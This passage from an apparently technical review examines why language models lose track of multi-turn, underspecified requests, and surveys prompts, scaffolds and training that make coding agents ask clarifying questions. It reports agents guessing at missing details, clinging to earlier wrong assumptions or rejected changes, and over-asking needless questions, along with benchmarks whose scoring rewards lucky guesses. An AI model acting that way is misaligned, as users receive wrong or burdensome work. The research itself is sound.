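Longer replies also went with lower scores. For each model and instruction, Laban and colleagues ranked the ten runs by average reply length. On programming tasks, the two runs with the shortest replies averaged 55.3 and the two with the longest averaged 42.5. Scores fell with length on every other task except Actions, where they rose from 41.5 to 50.8. This comparison is fairer than the one based on timing because every group contains the same instructions. But length may be another sign of answering early,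 since long replies are often full answers and short ones are often questions. A model that is already confused may also write more.

### Controlling when a model answers

An experiment can avoid these problems by controlling when the model has to answer. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, gave 11 models the facts of 1,035 medical cases a few at a time. In one version, the model saw the question at the start, with instructions to wait until it had enough information, and could change its answer later. In the other, the question came only in the last turn. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models on the largest set of cases.

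| Model | All facts at once | Question first, first answer | Question first, final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 86.0 |
| Med42-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.5 | 31.1 | 29.4 | 39.0 |

GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B often answered too early, but they had undone nearly all of the damage by the last turn. The other two models scored about 10 points lower at the end than they did when the question came last, so their early answers seem to have done lasting harm.

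A model can therefore sometimes recover from an early mistake. But these mistakes were unusually easy to correct, because the model only had to pick a different diagnosis. In a program, the same wrong assumption may appear in several places, and the model has to find them all.

### Removing the model's earlier replies

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are misled by what they wrote earlier. The researchers took 2,973 finished sharded conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and left the user's messages unchanged. The model then wrote its final answer again.

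Removing the five models' earlier replies raised their average score from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering only about a seventh of the roughly 19 points they had lost when details arrived in pieces. Scores rose by 22.3 points on Actions, where the model writes commands to other software, but fell by 13.3 points on programming. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower across all tasks.

On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Earlier replies can evidently help as well as harm. A draft program may contain work worth keeping, and a user's answer, such as "Yes, only the web server", may be hard to interpret if the model's question has been replaced with "Acknowledged". The small average gain may therefore understate the harm that bad replies do.

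The gain didn't come from shortening the conversation. In 264 of the conversations, Li and colleagues also tried repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 6.8 points with the long replacements and 6.9 with the short ones.

The researchers then took 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with full information, replaced one reply at a time, and had the model rewrite everything after that reply. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure overstates how well the method works, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and a failed conversation can go better by chance on a second run. With each conversation weighted equally, 31.5% of individual replacements helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% made the result worse.

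To measure the role of chance, Li and colleagues reran 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations with and without the changes. Replacing a single reply raised the score by 8.5 points more than rerunning the conversation unchanged. Replacing all the earlier replies and rewriting only the final answer raised it by 35.8 points more. This is good evidence that a model's own replies can cause failures, but it comes from one fairly small model and conversations the researchers chose because they had gone badly.

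Similar errors occur in real chats. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 continued 150 conversations from a public collection. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked 729 replies and found errors carried over from earlier replies in 14% of them. In one example, a user received code for plotting data and then asked for a different plotting method, but the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method.

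When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 errors of the three most common types disappeared. This is partly expected, since a model can't repeat a mistake that is no longer in the conversation, and some of the errors might also have disappeared in an ordinary rerun. In the same study, removing the earlier replies from sharded maths conversations recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

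### Misread intent and the silent user

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* argues that an early, tentative answer can be a sensible response to an incomplete request, as long as the user corrects it. Developers train models to be helpful and often penalize evasive replies, and many users would rather see a rough draft than answer a series of questions.

The simulated user in the sharded test rarely objects to the model's assumptions. It adds the next detail instead, so the model may take the lack of an objection as approval and treat the new message as a small addition.

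The paper divides success into understanding what the user wants and then doing it. If a model solves 95% of the tasks it understands but understands only half of them, it will solve about 48%. Better problem-solving could raise that to at most 50%. The paper also argues that larger models can't fix the misunderstandings, because people leave out information that no model can recover. That may be true of many real conversations, but it doesn't explain the results of the sharded test, where the user has supplied every detail by the last turn.

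To improve understanding, the researchers added a second model, called a mediator, between the user and the assistant:

1. A model compares failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks and writes a short list of rules for interpreting the user. The researchers set aside five examples from each kind of task for this.
2. The mediator reads the conversation so far and uses the rules to rewrite it as one complete request.
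3. The assistant receives only the rewritten request and answers it.

The table shows average scores on the programming, database, actions and maths tasks.

| Model | Full information | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

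The paper gives GPT-5.2's full-information average as 92.7, but its scores on the four tasks average 91.1.

These large gains could come from correcting misunderstandings or from removing the assistant's earlier replies, so they don't show that misunderstanding was the main problem. The mediator removes those replies because the assistant receives only the new request. One published rule has the mediator collect details from the user's messages while "ignoring AI responses". The largest gains, of 40 to 46 points, came on Actions, the same task that benefited most when Li and colleagues removed earlier replies.

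The mediator did more than shorten the conversation. With GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary raised the average only from 53.6 to 54.7, and the memory system Mem0 raised it to 56.5. A plain summary may preserve the assistant's wrong assumptions along with the user's facts. The researchers hope the mediator can learn how a particular person expresses things, but they tested it only on simulated conversations with little variety in user behavior.

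### When users do correct the model

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), users first gave wrong values and then corrected them one by one, but models often kept to their earlier reasoning. This suggests that a silent user is not the main problem. GPT-4o attributed 70–90% of the errors in the study's conversations to earlier replies, although a model asked to explain a wrong answer may too readily attribute it to a similar mistake earlier in the conversation. Final answers resembled the previous reply about as closely when they were right as when they were wrong, so the models seem to reuse earlier work whether or not it is sound.

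Models can also hold on to a proposal the user has withdrawn. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts 414 of Laban and colleagues' tasks so that the user proposes a change and then accepts or rejects it. On the log server, the user might suggest keeping 60 days of logs and then decide to stay with 90. The table shows average accuracy for eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

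| What the user does | Everything in one message | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| States the task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Also clarifies a detail without changing it | – | 51.0% |
| Proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

A rejected change leaves the task as it was, yet it lowered the models' scores by about 8 points in both settings. The single-message setting had no earlier reply to hold on to, so models must have some difficulty telling which of the user's own statements still apply. In a larger group of ten models, about 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected detail.

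In the newest models, the drop had mostly disappeared on programming but not on other tasks. When details arrived over several turns without any proposed change, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell only from 96% to 93% on programming, but from 95% to 77% on maths and from 94% to 43% on database tasks. Five models of very different ability all scored 42% or 43% on the multi-turn database tasks, so something in the test itself, such as unclear wording about which columns to return, may be limiting the scores.

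In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) also had the simulated user make explicit corrections. Each conversation contained two new details, two corrections and two switches to a related task. GPT-5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on maths, but only from 86% to 80%, or three tasks out of 50, on repairing real software. A coding agent can reread the files and run the program, which may help it notice that an old assumption no longer holds.

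The simulated user's silence can explain only part of the problem, because models also fail when users object. Misleading early answers are also an incomplete explanation, since models sometimes fail without any earlier reply, and removing the replies left most of the average loss in place.

### Repeating what the user has said

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding the model. In one, the user restated every detail in an extra message at the end. In the other, each new message repeated all the earlier details before adding a new one. The table shows average scores on the same four kinds of task.

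| How the model received the details | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, with earlier details repeated in every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, with everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| As a list in a single message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| As the original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |

Restating all the details at the end recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, while repeating them in every turn recovered less than a fifth. Part of the difference may come from an extra attempt, because the model can answer once when the last detail arrives and again after the final restatement, and the better answer counts.

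The reminder at the end also helps separate the two explanations. It contains the same details as the list in the fourth row, so the main difference is the old conversation above it. With that conversation present, GPT-4o scored about 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini about 18 points lower, even though the last message gave all the details together. The models' old replies probably caused much of this drop, since the user's earlier messages contained nothing false. But restating the details also raised GPT-4o's score by 17.5 points while those replies were still there, so scattered information must lower scores too. In *SWE-Clar*, agents that finished their questions before coding may have done better for both reasons, because they had all the answers before they had written any code to hold on to.

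Making the model less random does little to help. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's unreliability from 16.0 to 6.8 points with full information, but its unreliability in sharded conversations stayed at about 50 points. A model that always picks its most likely next word can still start from a wrong assumption, and it may make the same mistake on every run.

A chat system can't easily time a final reminder because it can't predict which message will be the user's last, though the user often knows. Laban and colleagues suggest that the user ask the model to consolidate everything the user has said so far, then paste the result into a new conversation, which comes close to the single list. The user should read the text before pasting it, because the model may have included its own guess of 30 days among the user's requirements.

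## Prompts and scaffolds that get agents to ask

Pasting a consolidated request into a new conversation fixes a misunderstanding after it happens. Without retraining the model, developers can try to prevent misunderstandings by changing an agent's instructions or scaffold so that it asks earlier. Some of these changes have large effects, but a rule that works well in one product may do little in another.

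### Instructions for commercial coding agents

For HiL-Dynamics, released in May 2026, Trinh and colleagues ran four coding products on tasks from HiL-Bench: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the open-source OpenCode with GLM-5.1. The first three have built-in question tools, and the researchers added one to OpenCode, which has none.

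The agents seldom used these tools with default prompts. Trinh and colleagues partly blame the scaffolds, some of which strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code.

The researchers then made three changes. They added a skill file, a set of instructions for a particular kind of work, that explained when to ask and how to word a question. They repeated its main points in the system prompt. They also gave agents with a built-in question tool a second one, because they suspected that training or default prompts might be restricting use of the first. These agents used the new tool much more than the built-in one, which fits that suspicion.

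All the agents improved, but by very different amounts. Codex rose from 7% to 53% pass@3, while Claude Code rose only from 3% to 15%. Two changes to the wording help explain the difference:

- **A "must ask" mandate.** The instructions said that the agent must ask and would fail the task if it didn't. Codex went from 0.5 questions per run to 4.7. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per run and reached 12%.
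- **A ban on inferring answers.** The original skill file let an agent skip a question if it could find the answer in the codebase. The new wording said that even implicit answers in the code were not good enough. This improved Claude Code's pass@3 by 22% but did nothing more for Codex.

Much of Codex's gain comes from asking more questions. Each question resolves at most one of a task's three to five blockers, so an agent that asks once every two runs will almost always fail, while one that asks 4.7 questions per run can resolve every blocker.

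Claude Code seems to have stayed silent for a different reason. It would find a pattern in the code, treat that as the answer and conclude that it had nothing to ask. A stronger instruction to ask when information is missing has little effect on an agent that thinks it has the information. The ban removed that reason for not asking, but it added less than 3 percentage points to the score. The 22% must be a relative increase, since Claude Code's best score was 15%.

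Codex's rise also doesn't show the effect of the words "must ask" alone, because the version that reached 53% also included the ban, and the researchers compared it with the default product, which had neither the skill file nor the extra tool. Even at 53%, Codex was far below the 80–90% that agents reach on these tasks with full information.

### What a rule to ask can cost

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the benchmark can't measure how these rules would affect ordinary work. The warning that an agent will fail unless it asks is accurate on HiL-Bench but would be false if the instructions were complete. An agent working on the log server might follow the ban on inference by asking where the logs are stored, even when the configuration file gives the path. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that stronger prompts made one model ask about nearly every report, whether or not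 it was complete.

*Ask Questions If Underspecified*, a skill that the security company Trail of Bits publishes for Claude Code, gives milder instructions. It tells the agent to ask when a request has several plausible readings or leaves key details unclear, but not when a quick, low-risk look at the files could supply the answer. The agent should ask only as many questions as it needs to avoid doing the wrong work. The system prompt in *LHAW* (2026), a study of underspecified long tasks, is milder still. It stresses precision and mentions a question tool, but lets the agent decide whether to use it.

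These versions match the value-of-information rule better, since an agent shouldn't interrupt the user for something it can look up. But the exception that prevents needless questions in the Trail of Bits skill closely resembles the one Claude Code used to avoid asking on HiL-Bench. A developer who includes it should check what the agent counts as an answer. A 90-day setting in a configuration file is reasonable evidence about the age limit, but a pattern the agent noticed elsewhere in the code is much weaker evidence.

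### Planning modes

Some coding products separate planning from coding. In Codex, a user can turn on a planning mode by typing "/plan" or pressing Shift+Tab. According to the blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), Codex then gathers context, identifies ambiguities and proposes a structured plan before it writes any code. On the log server, it could read both configuration files, see that one sets retention to 30 days and the other to 90, and ask which applies before deleting any logs.

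The post recommends adding rules to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. Under its sample rules, the agent should ask when a task has no success criteria, depends on an unstated operating system or an outside service, or uses an undefined business term. If the agent sees several possible interpretations, it should offer them as numbered options. The post also advises users to save fully automatic mode for repetitive, well-specified jobs.

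Its claim that planning mode recovers 80 percentage points of accuracy is overstated. The number comes from *ClarEval*, in which a baseline model solved 9% of programming tasks with vague instructions and 89% with clarified ones. That gap measures the benefit of having every missing detail, and the comparison didn't include a planning mode. An agent that plans first gains only the details it asks about.

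In *SWE-Clar*, GPT-5.6 Luna passed about twice as many tasks when it had to ask all its questions before coding. But some scaffolds discourage questions during coding, so if a gap becomes visible only then, the agent will probably guess.

### A second agent that looks for gaps

An agent that is busy fixing a bug may not stop to consider whether it understood the request. In *Ask or Assume*, Edwards and Schuster therefore gave that job to a second agent. They tested the idea on shortened reports from SWE-bench Verified, using the OpenHands scaffold:

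1. The main agent explores the code and starts on the fix.
2. An intent agent reads the record of the work so far and judges whether the main agent lacks a detail.
3. If so, it requests a clarification. If not, the work goes on.
4. The main agent continues with any new information, and the intent agent keeps checking.

The first version, from March 2026, reported results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the June revision added Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. The table uses the revised figures given in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*.

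| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 54.8% | – |
| Single agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Main agent and intent agent | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full information | 70.4% | 72.8% |

For Claude, the missing details cost 15.6 points. The single agent recovered 41% of that loss, and the pair recovered 94%.

With the intent agent, Claude also asked mainly about tasks that it found hard to solve by guessing. It asked on 68.8% of tasks, about three questions each time. It solved 76.9% of the tasks where it asked nothing, and the no-interaction version solved almost the same share of them, 77.6%. On the tasks where it did ask, it solved 66%. These figures imply that the no-interaction version solved only about 44% of those tasks.

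Kimi got the same overall result but asked far more questions. It asked on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.7 questions per task, which a real user would find much more tiresome.

The two designs also asked at different times. Claude with the intent agent asked 42% of its questions early in the run and 43% in the middle. As a single agent, it asked 44% late, when it may already have written code based on a guess. This suggests the intent agent helps partly by noticing gaps sooner. But it also uses extra computation, and the comparison doesn't show how much a single agent would gain by spending the same computation on checking its own understanding.

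The advantage was much smaller on short programming problems. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested the intent-agent method with four models on *ClarifyCodeBench*, including 80 complete tasks. On average, the models asked about only slightly more of the missing details with the intent agent than when they decided for themselves, and a smaller share of their questions addressed one. A short problem gives an intent agent little to read beyond the request, so the method may suit long jobs better.

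### Calculating which question to ask

A scaffold can also calculate whether a question is worth asking. Suri and colleagues built SAGE-Agent for tool calls, which are commands with named parameters. On the log server, a deletion tool might need two: whose logs to delete (web server, database or security) and an age limit (30 or 90 days). If the user just says "remove the old logs", SAGE-Agent would proceed like this:

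1. A language model lists the possible tool calls and marks the parameters that the user left open.
2. The software gives each call a probability. A parameter that the user specified counts as certain, and one with *n* possible values gets 1/*n*. Here each of the six possible calls has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.
3. The model writes possible questions, and the software calculates how much each would raise the chance of making the right call.
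4. It subtracts 0.5 for each time the agent has already asked about the same parameter, then asks the question with the highest score.
5. The answer rules out some values, and the calculation starts again.

For step 3, the software groups the calls by the answer they would match. It then applies this formula:

value of a question = sum of the highest probability in each group − highest probability now

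Asking whose logs to delete splits the possible calls into three groups, so its value is 3/6 − 1/6 = 1/3. Asking about the age limit splits them into two, so its value is 2/6 − 1/6 = 1/6. The agent therefore asks whose logs first. If the user answers "the web server's", two calls remain, each with a probability of 1/2, and the value of asking about age rises to 1/2.

The agent acts when one call is probable enough, when it has used up its questions, or when the best question scores less than a tenth of the probability of the best call. This rule works poorly if the user doesn't know the age limit, because asking again scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the agent goes ahead with a 50% chance of using the wrong limit.

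It would do the same for a harmless search, because the formula measures only the chance of a correct call, not the damage from a wrong one. The calculation by Dong and colleagues does include the stakes, as does *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which shows mathematically that choosing questions purely to reduce uncertainty is a special case of weighing their effect on the task. Assuming equal probabilities is another simplification, since a user who complains about a slow website probably means the web server's logs.

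Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on requests about documents, vehicles, stocks, travel and files. The table shows results with GPT-4o, an older model. "Correct calls" is the share of tool calls with the right parameters.

| Method | Ambiguous requests: correct calls | Questions per task | Complete requests: correct calls | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question tool only | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
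| Question tool, with parameter details in the prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

On ambiguous requests, telling the model which parameters each tool needs and what values they can take raised the rate of correct calls by almost 13 points, and the calculation added 4 more. The calculation was more useful for reducing questions, which it cut by almost half. Raising the penalty for repetition from 0 to 0.5 contributed to this, removing 18–27% of the questions while changing the other scores by less than 3%.

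SAGE-Agent asked roughly one question per task even when the request was complete. Suri and colleagues describe this as close to the ideal of zero, but a user who has specified everything would probably disagree.

### Separating two kinds of doubt

SAGE-Agent needs a list of parameters, which many tasks don't have. A simpler method is to have the model rate its own uncertainty, but a single rating mixes two kinds. An agent may be unsure what the user means, such as which logs they are referring to, and only the user can settle that. It may also understand the request but be unsure whether its command will work, which it can often find out by testing the command.

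Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, wrote a prompt that separates them. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It reasons about the situation.
2. It rates its doubt about the request from 0 to 1 and explains the rating. A 0 means that the request has exactly one correct reading, 0.5 that the agent would be guessing a preference, and 1 that critical details are missing.
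3. It proposes an action.
4. It rates its confidence that the action will help, again with an explanation.
5. If its doubt about the request is 0.5 or more, it has to ask instead of acting.

The agent rates the request before it chooses an action, so it has not yet made a choice that it might try to justify. The ratings and explanations stay in its history for later steps.

Matsnev tested the prompt on shopping tasks and simulated household tasks, removing details from half the tasks of each type. A shopping request might lose the colour and material but keep the product and price limit. Two comparison prompts had the agent give a single confidence score, and all three prompts told it to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. The F1 score works like Ask-F1 but counts tasks, so it is higher when an agent asks on incomplete tasks and doesn't ask on the others. The table shows averages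 across five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Method | F1, shopping | F1, household |
|---|---|---|
| One score, not kept in the history | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One score, kept in the history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Two separate scores | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking on every task | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last row is calculated, not measured. When half the tasks are incomplete, an agent that always asks has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.67. By F1, models using two scores did no better than constant asking on household tasks, and worse on shopping tasks. Accuracy is a fairer measure, because constant asking would be right only half the time. With two scores, the models were right on 68% of household tasks, up from 58% with one score and no history. On shopping tasks they were right 49% of the time, which is no better than chance.

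GPT-OSS-120B was right on only 21% of the shopping tasks, so it must have asked about complete requests more often than incomplete ones. It may have asked about complete requests because it couldn't find anything in the shop that matched the details.

The right threshold also depends on the model. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, DeepSeek's F1 on household tasks rose from 0.72 to 0.88, while GPT-5.1's fell from 0.64 to 0.07 because it almost stopped asking. A developer would have to tune the threshold for each model, much as Trinh and colleagues had to tune their instructions for each product.

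Matsnev warns that the extra ratings distract agents from their work, an effect he calls capability dilution. In some failed runs, the agent wrote at length about whether the request was clear and gave its action little thought. Average task success fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two, but with roughly 2,500 runs per method, a difference that small could be chance. The evidence is stronger on some harder tasks, such as those on simulated websites, where GPT-5.1's success fell from 32.1% to 19.2%, though that test had only about 100 tasks.

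The models were also overconfident. GPT-5.1's stated confidence was higher than its success rate on every set of tasks, so an agent that used these ratings as probabilities in a value-of-information calculation would ask too few questions.

### Testing whether the answer would change the program

In programming, a scaffold can test whether an answer matters instead of relying on the model's rating. *CONTRA* does this in four steps:

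1. The model writes many possible questions over several rounds, each with two plausible answers.
2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's behaviour and questions that the instruction already answers. To drop a question as answered, it has to cite the text that settles it.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on one answer and three based on the other, then runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if the two groups give different results on at least one input. At least two of the three programs in a group must agree on a result for it to count.
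4. It asks the remaining questions one at a time, up to five, and skips any that an earlier answer has settled.

An older method, ClarifyGPT, also compares programs, but it generates them all from the same vague request. If the programs give different results, the request may be unclear or one program may have a bug. Starting from two specific answers to a question links the difference in results to that question, and the agreement rule makes a single bug less likely to affect the outcome.

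Fang and colleagues compared the methods using GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows averages over the four models. Needless questions on the 80 complete tasks lower precision.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Intent agent from *Ask or Assume* | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
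| *CONTRA* | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

*CONTRA* found twice as many missing details as models deciding for themselves, without asking a larger share of needless questions, but it still missed more than 60% of them. Some of the missed details may not have mattered, since readers can infer some of *ClarifyCodeBench*'s deleted sentences from the rest of the problem.

*CONTRA* also scored higher than two complete coding products when all three used Qwen3.8-27B. Its F1 was 19.9%, compared with 10.6% for OpenHands and 9.6% for Claude Code. This is a weak test of Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models. Fang and colleagues have released a Claude Code plugin that reports decisions that need the user's input.

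On the log server, the model would make up the files for its test. If it included a 60-day-old log, scripts with 30-day and 90-day limits would treat that log differently, so the agent would ask about the limit even if the real server had no logs that old. The test shows that the answer could matter, but not whether it does in this case or how much harm a wrong guess would do.

Writing six programs for every question also takes a lot of compute, and the program test helps less than the check for questions that the instruction already answers. With GPT-5-mini, leaving out the program test lowered precision from 36.2% to 28.0% but raised recall from 34.6% to 38.9%, because the test had also removed some good questions. Leaving out the check for already answered questions lowered both, precision to 26.5% and recall to 32.4%. That check needs no extra programs, and a developer could add a similar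 rule to an ordinary prompt by requiring the agent to cite the line that settles a detail before it decides not to ask.

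## How training discourages questions, and how it can teach them

Prompts and scaffolds don't change the model itself, so they have to counteract any habits it learned in training. Two common practices probably teach models to guess. Raters compare individual replies without seeing how the conversation would continue after each one, and benchmarks score agents on tasks where nobody is available to answer questions. The evidence that these practices cause guessing is mostly indirect. There is better evidence that training can teach models to ask, though most of it comes from small models and simulated users.

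### Judging one reply at a time

In preference training, a rater reads a conversation and picks the better of two possible replies, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like the preferred one. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest that this puts questions at a disadvantage. On the log server, one reply might be a finished script that deletes logs older than 30 days, while the other asks how old a log must be. The rater doesn't see what happens next, so the script looks better than a question that seems only to delay the work. They offer this explanation as speculation and did not study raters.

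In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing it. They first compared GPT-3.5 with people, using 100 conversations from each of three collections. At each point where the supporter, teacher or fundraiser spoke, GPT-3.5 was given the conversation so far and wrote its own message. GPT-4 then labelled the questions. A clarifying question checks what the other person meant, while a follow-up asks for more about something already understood. The table gives each kind as a share of messages.

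| Conversations | Clarifying, people | Clarifying, GPT-3.5 | Follow-up, people | Follow-up, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.1% | 0% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| English lessons | 3.8% | 0.6% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Requests for donations | 0.3% | 0% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

This comparison is dated, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old. It also involved conversation rather than tasks, and even the people in it rarely asked clarifying questions.

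To find out where the difference came from, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, in two stages and tested it at ten points in each. The first stage, learning to imitate example conversations, had no clear effect. During the second, preference training, the timing of the model's questions and acknowledgements moved further from people's. Clarifying questions did not become less frequent, making up 0.5% of the model's messages before preference training and 0.9% afterwards, a difference within the margin of error. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16%. In a separate set of Llama 7B models trained on human preferences, questions and acknowledgements became 7–12% less frequent on average, depending on the training method.

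One possible reason is that, in the preference data for Mistral, only 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. However, that count includes every kind of question, even offers of further help, and the dataset is synthetic, so it can't show what human raters prefer. Preference training may well discourage models from checking what a user means, but clarifying questions were too rare in these experiments to show whether it does.

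### Benchmarks with nobody to ask

Most coding benchmarks come with complete instructions and no user to answer questions. An agent that ends its run with a question scores 0, while an agent that guesses with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so even an unlikely guess is better than asking. Even if a benchmark let the agent ask, a lucky guess would score the same as a question followed by correct work.

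Trinh and colleagues argue that this creates a misleading cycle in which high scores encourage companies to deploy agents, whose bad guesses then appear in real work that the benchmark did not cover. The flaw in the scoring follows directly from the rules, but its effect on models is an inference. That effect depends on how much developers train on such tasks or use the scores to choose between versions of a model, which Trinh and colleagues did not measure.

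### Scoring a question by what happens next

If raters undervalue questions because they see only one reply, they could instead judge where each reply leads. Zhang and colleagues tested this on factual questions that people had typed into Google, many with several correct answers. One example used the word "football", which different users understand differently. Their method works as follows:

1. Each correct answer to a question stands for one simulated user who wants that answer.
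2. The model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question.
4. The model answers each user in light of that reply.
5. A clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users it satisfies straight away.
6. Training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely. If there is a tie, the direct answer wins.

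Suppose three users all type "remove the old logs", and two mean logs older than 90 days while one means logs older than 30. A script with a 90-day limit satisfies two of the three, so it scores 2/3. If asking for the age limit leads to the right script for everyone, the question scores 3/3 and is preferred. If all three users mean 90 days, both replies score 3/3 and the tie goes to the script, which discourages needless questions.

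Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the expected answers it gave.

| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
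| Always asks, then trained on where questions lead | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Decides whether to ask, trained on where replies lead | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The third and fourth methods ranked the same candidate questions and differed only in their scoring, so comparing them gives good evidence that ratings of single replies are a poor guide to which question to ask. The comparison doesn't show that raters prefer answers over questions, because all the candidates were questions.

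Some of the improvement probably didn't come from clarification. Llama 2 gained 12.9 points on unambiguous questions, which needed no clarification, and 11.4 on ambiguous ones. The simulated user knew the expected answer, and although Zhang and colleagues rejected replies that contained it, a reply could still hint at it. A real person who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so they couldn't give such hints.

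The models also learned what to ask better than when to ask. When Llama 2 could choose, it asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. Human labels are an imperfect standard because the training encouraged the model to ask only when it could use the reply. But the model also kept only about a quarter of the gain from always asking when it chose for itself.

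*CollabLLM* (2025) also bases its rewards on later turns of the conversation. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted CollabLLM's method to the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and tested it on AskMind, a set of questions with missing information. The share of correct answers rose from 38.7% to 44.8%. The share of tasks in which the model obtained every missing detail rose only from 24.2% to 25.9%, so most of the improvement in correct answers seems to come from something other than more complete questioning. These results are weak evidence about the original CollabLLM because a rival team adapted the method and used its own training data.

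### Learning from examples of good questions

In supervised training, developers show a model incomplete tasks with the questions it should ask, and the model learns to imitate those questions. *ClarifyCoder* (2025) applies this approach to models that write code.

For *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues made 3,000 such examples from real bug reports. DeepSeek-V3 removed details from each report, compared the short version with the original, and turned the missing details into questions. The researchers then discarded any question that mentioned something found only in the original. Otherwise, a model trained on these examples might have learned to ask about a function whose name it could not have known.

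After this training, Qwen3 8B had learned to ask clarifying questions, but they helped only a little. A coding agent solved 24.2% of shortened reports with the model's help and 22.4% without it. The model had not learned to check whether it needed to ask. It often asked for details that the report already contained, and it reused the same general questions from one report to the next.

Imitation did better in experiments by Huang and colleagues, where it raised Qwen3-4B's score on travel planning from 26.7% to 50.5%. But on Telepathy, a guessing game outside the training set, the model scored 49.1% before imitation training and 39.0% after it. The model improved on another unfamiliar task, so imitation doesn't always transfer badly, but habits learned from one kind of conversation can hurt a model in another.

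### Rewarding questions that find a blocker

Reinforcement learning scores the questions that the model itself writes, so it can correct habits that imitation leaves in place, but it can also create new bad habits. An agent rewarded for every question would learn to keep asking. Rewarding it only for the missing details it uncovers wouldn't solve this, because extra questions would still carry no penalty.

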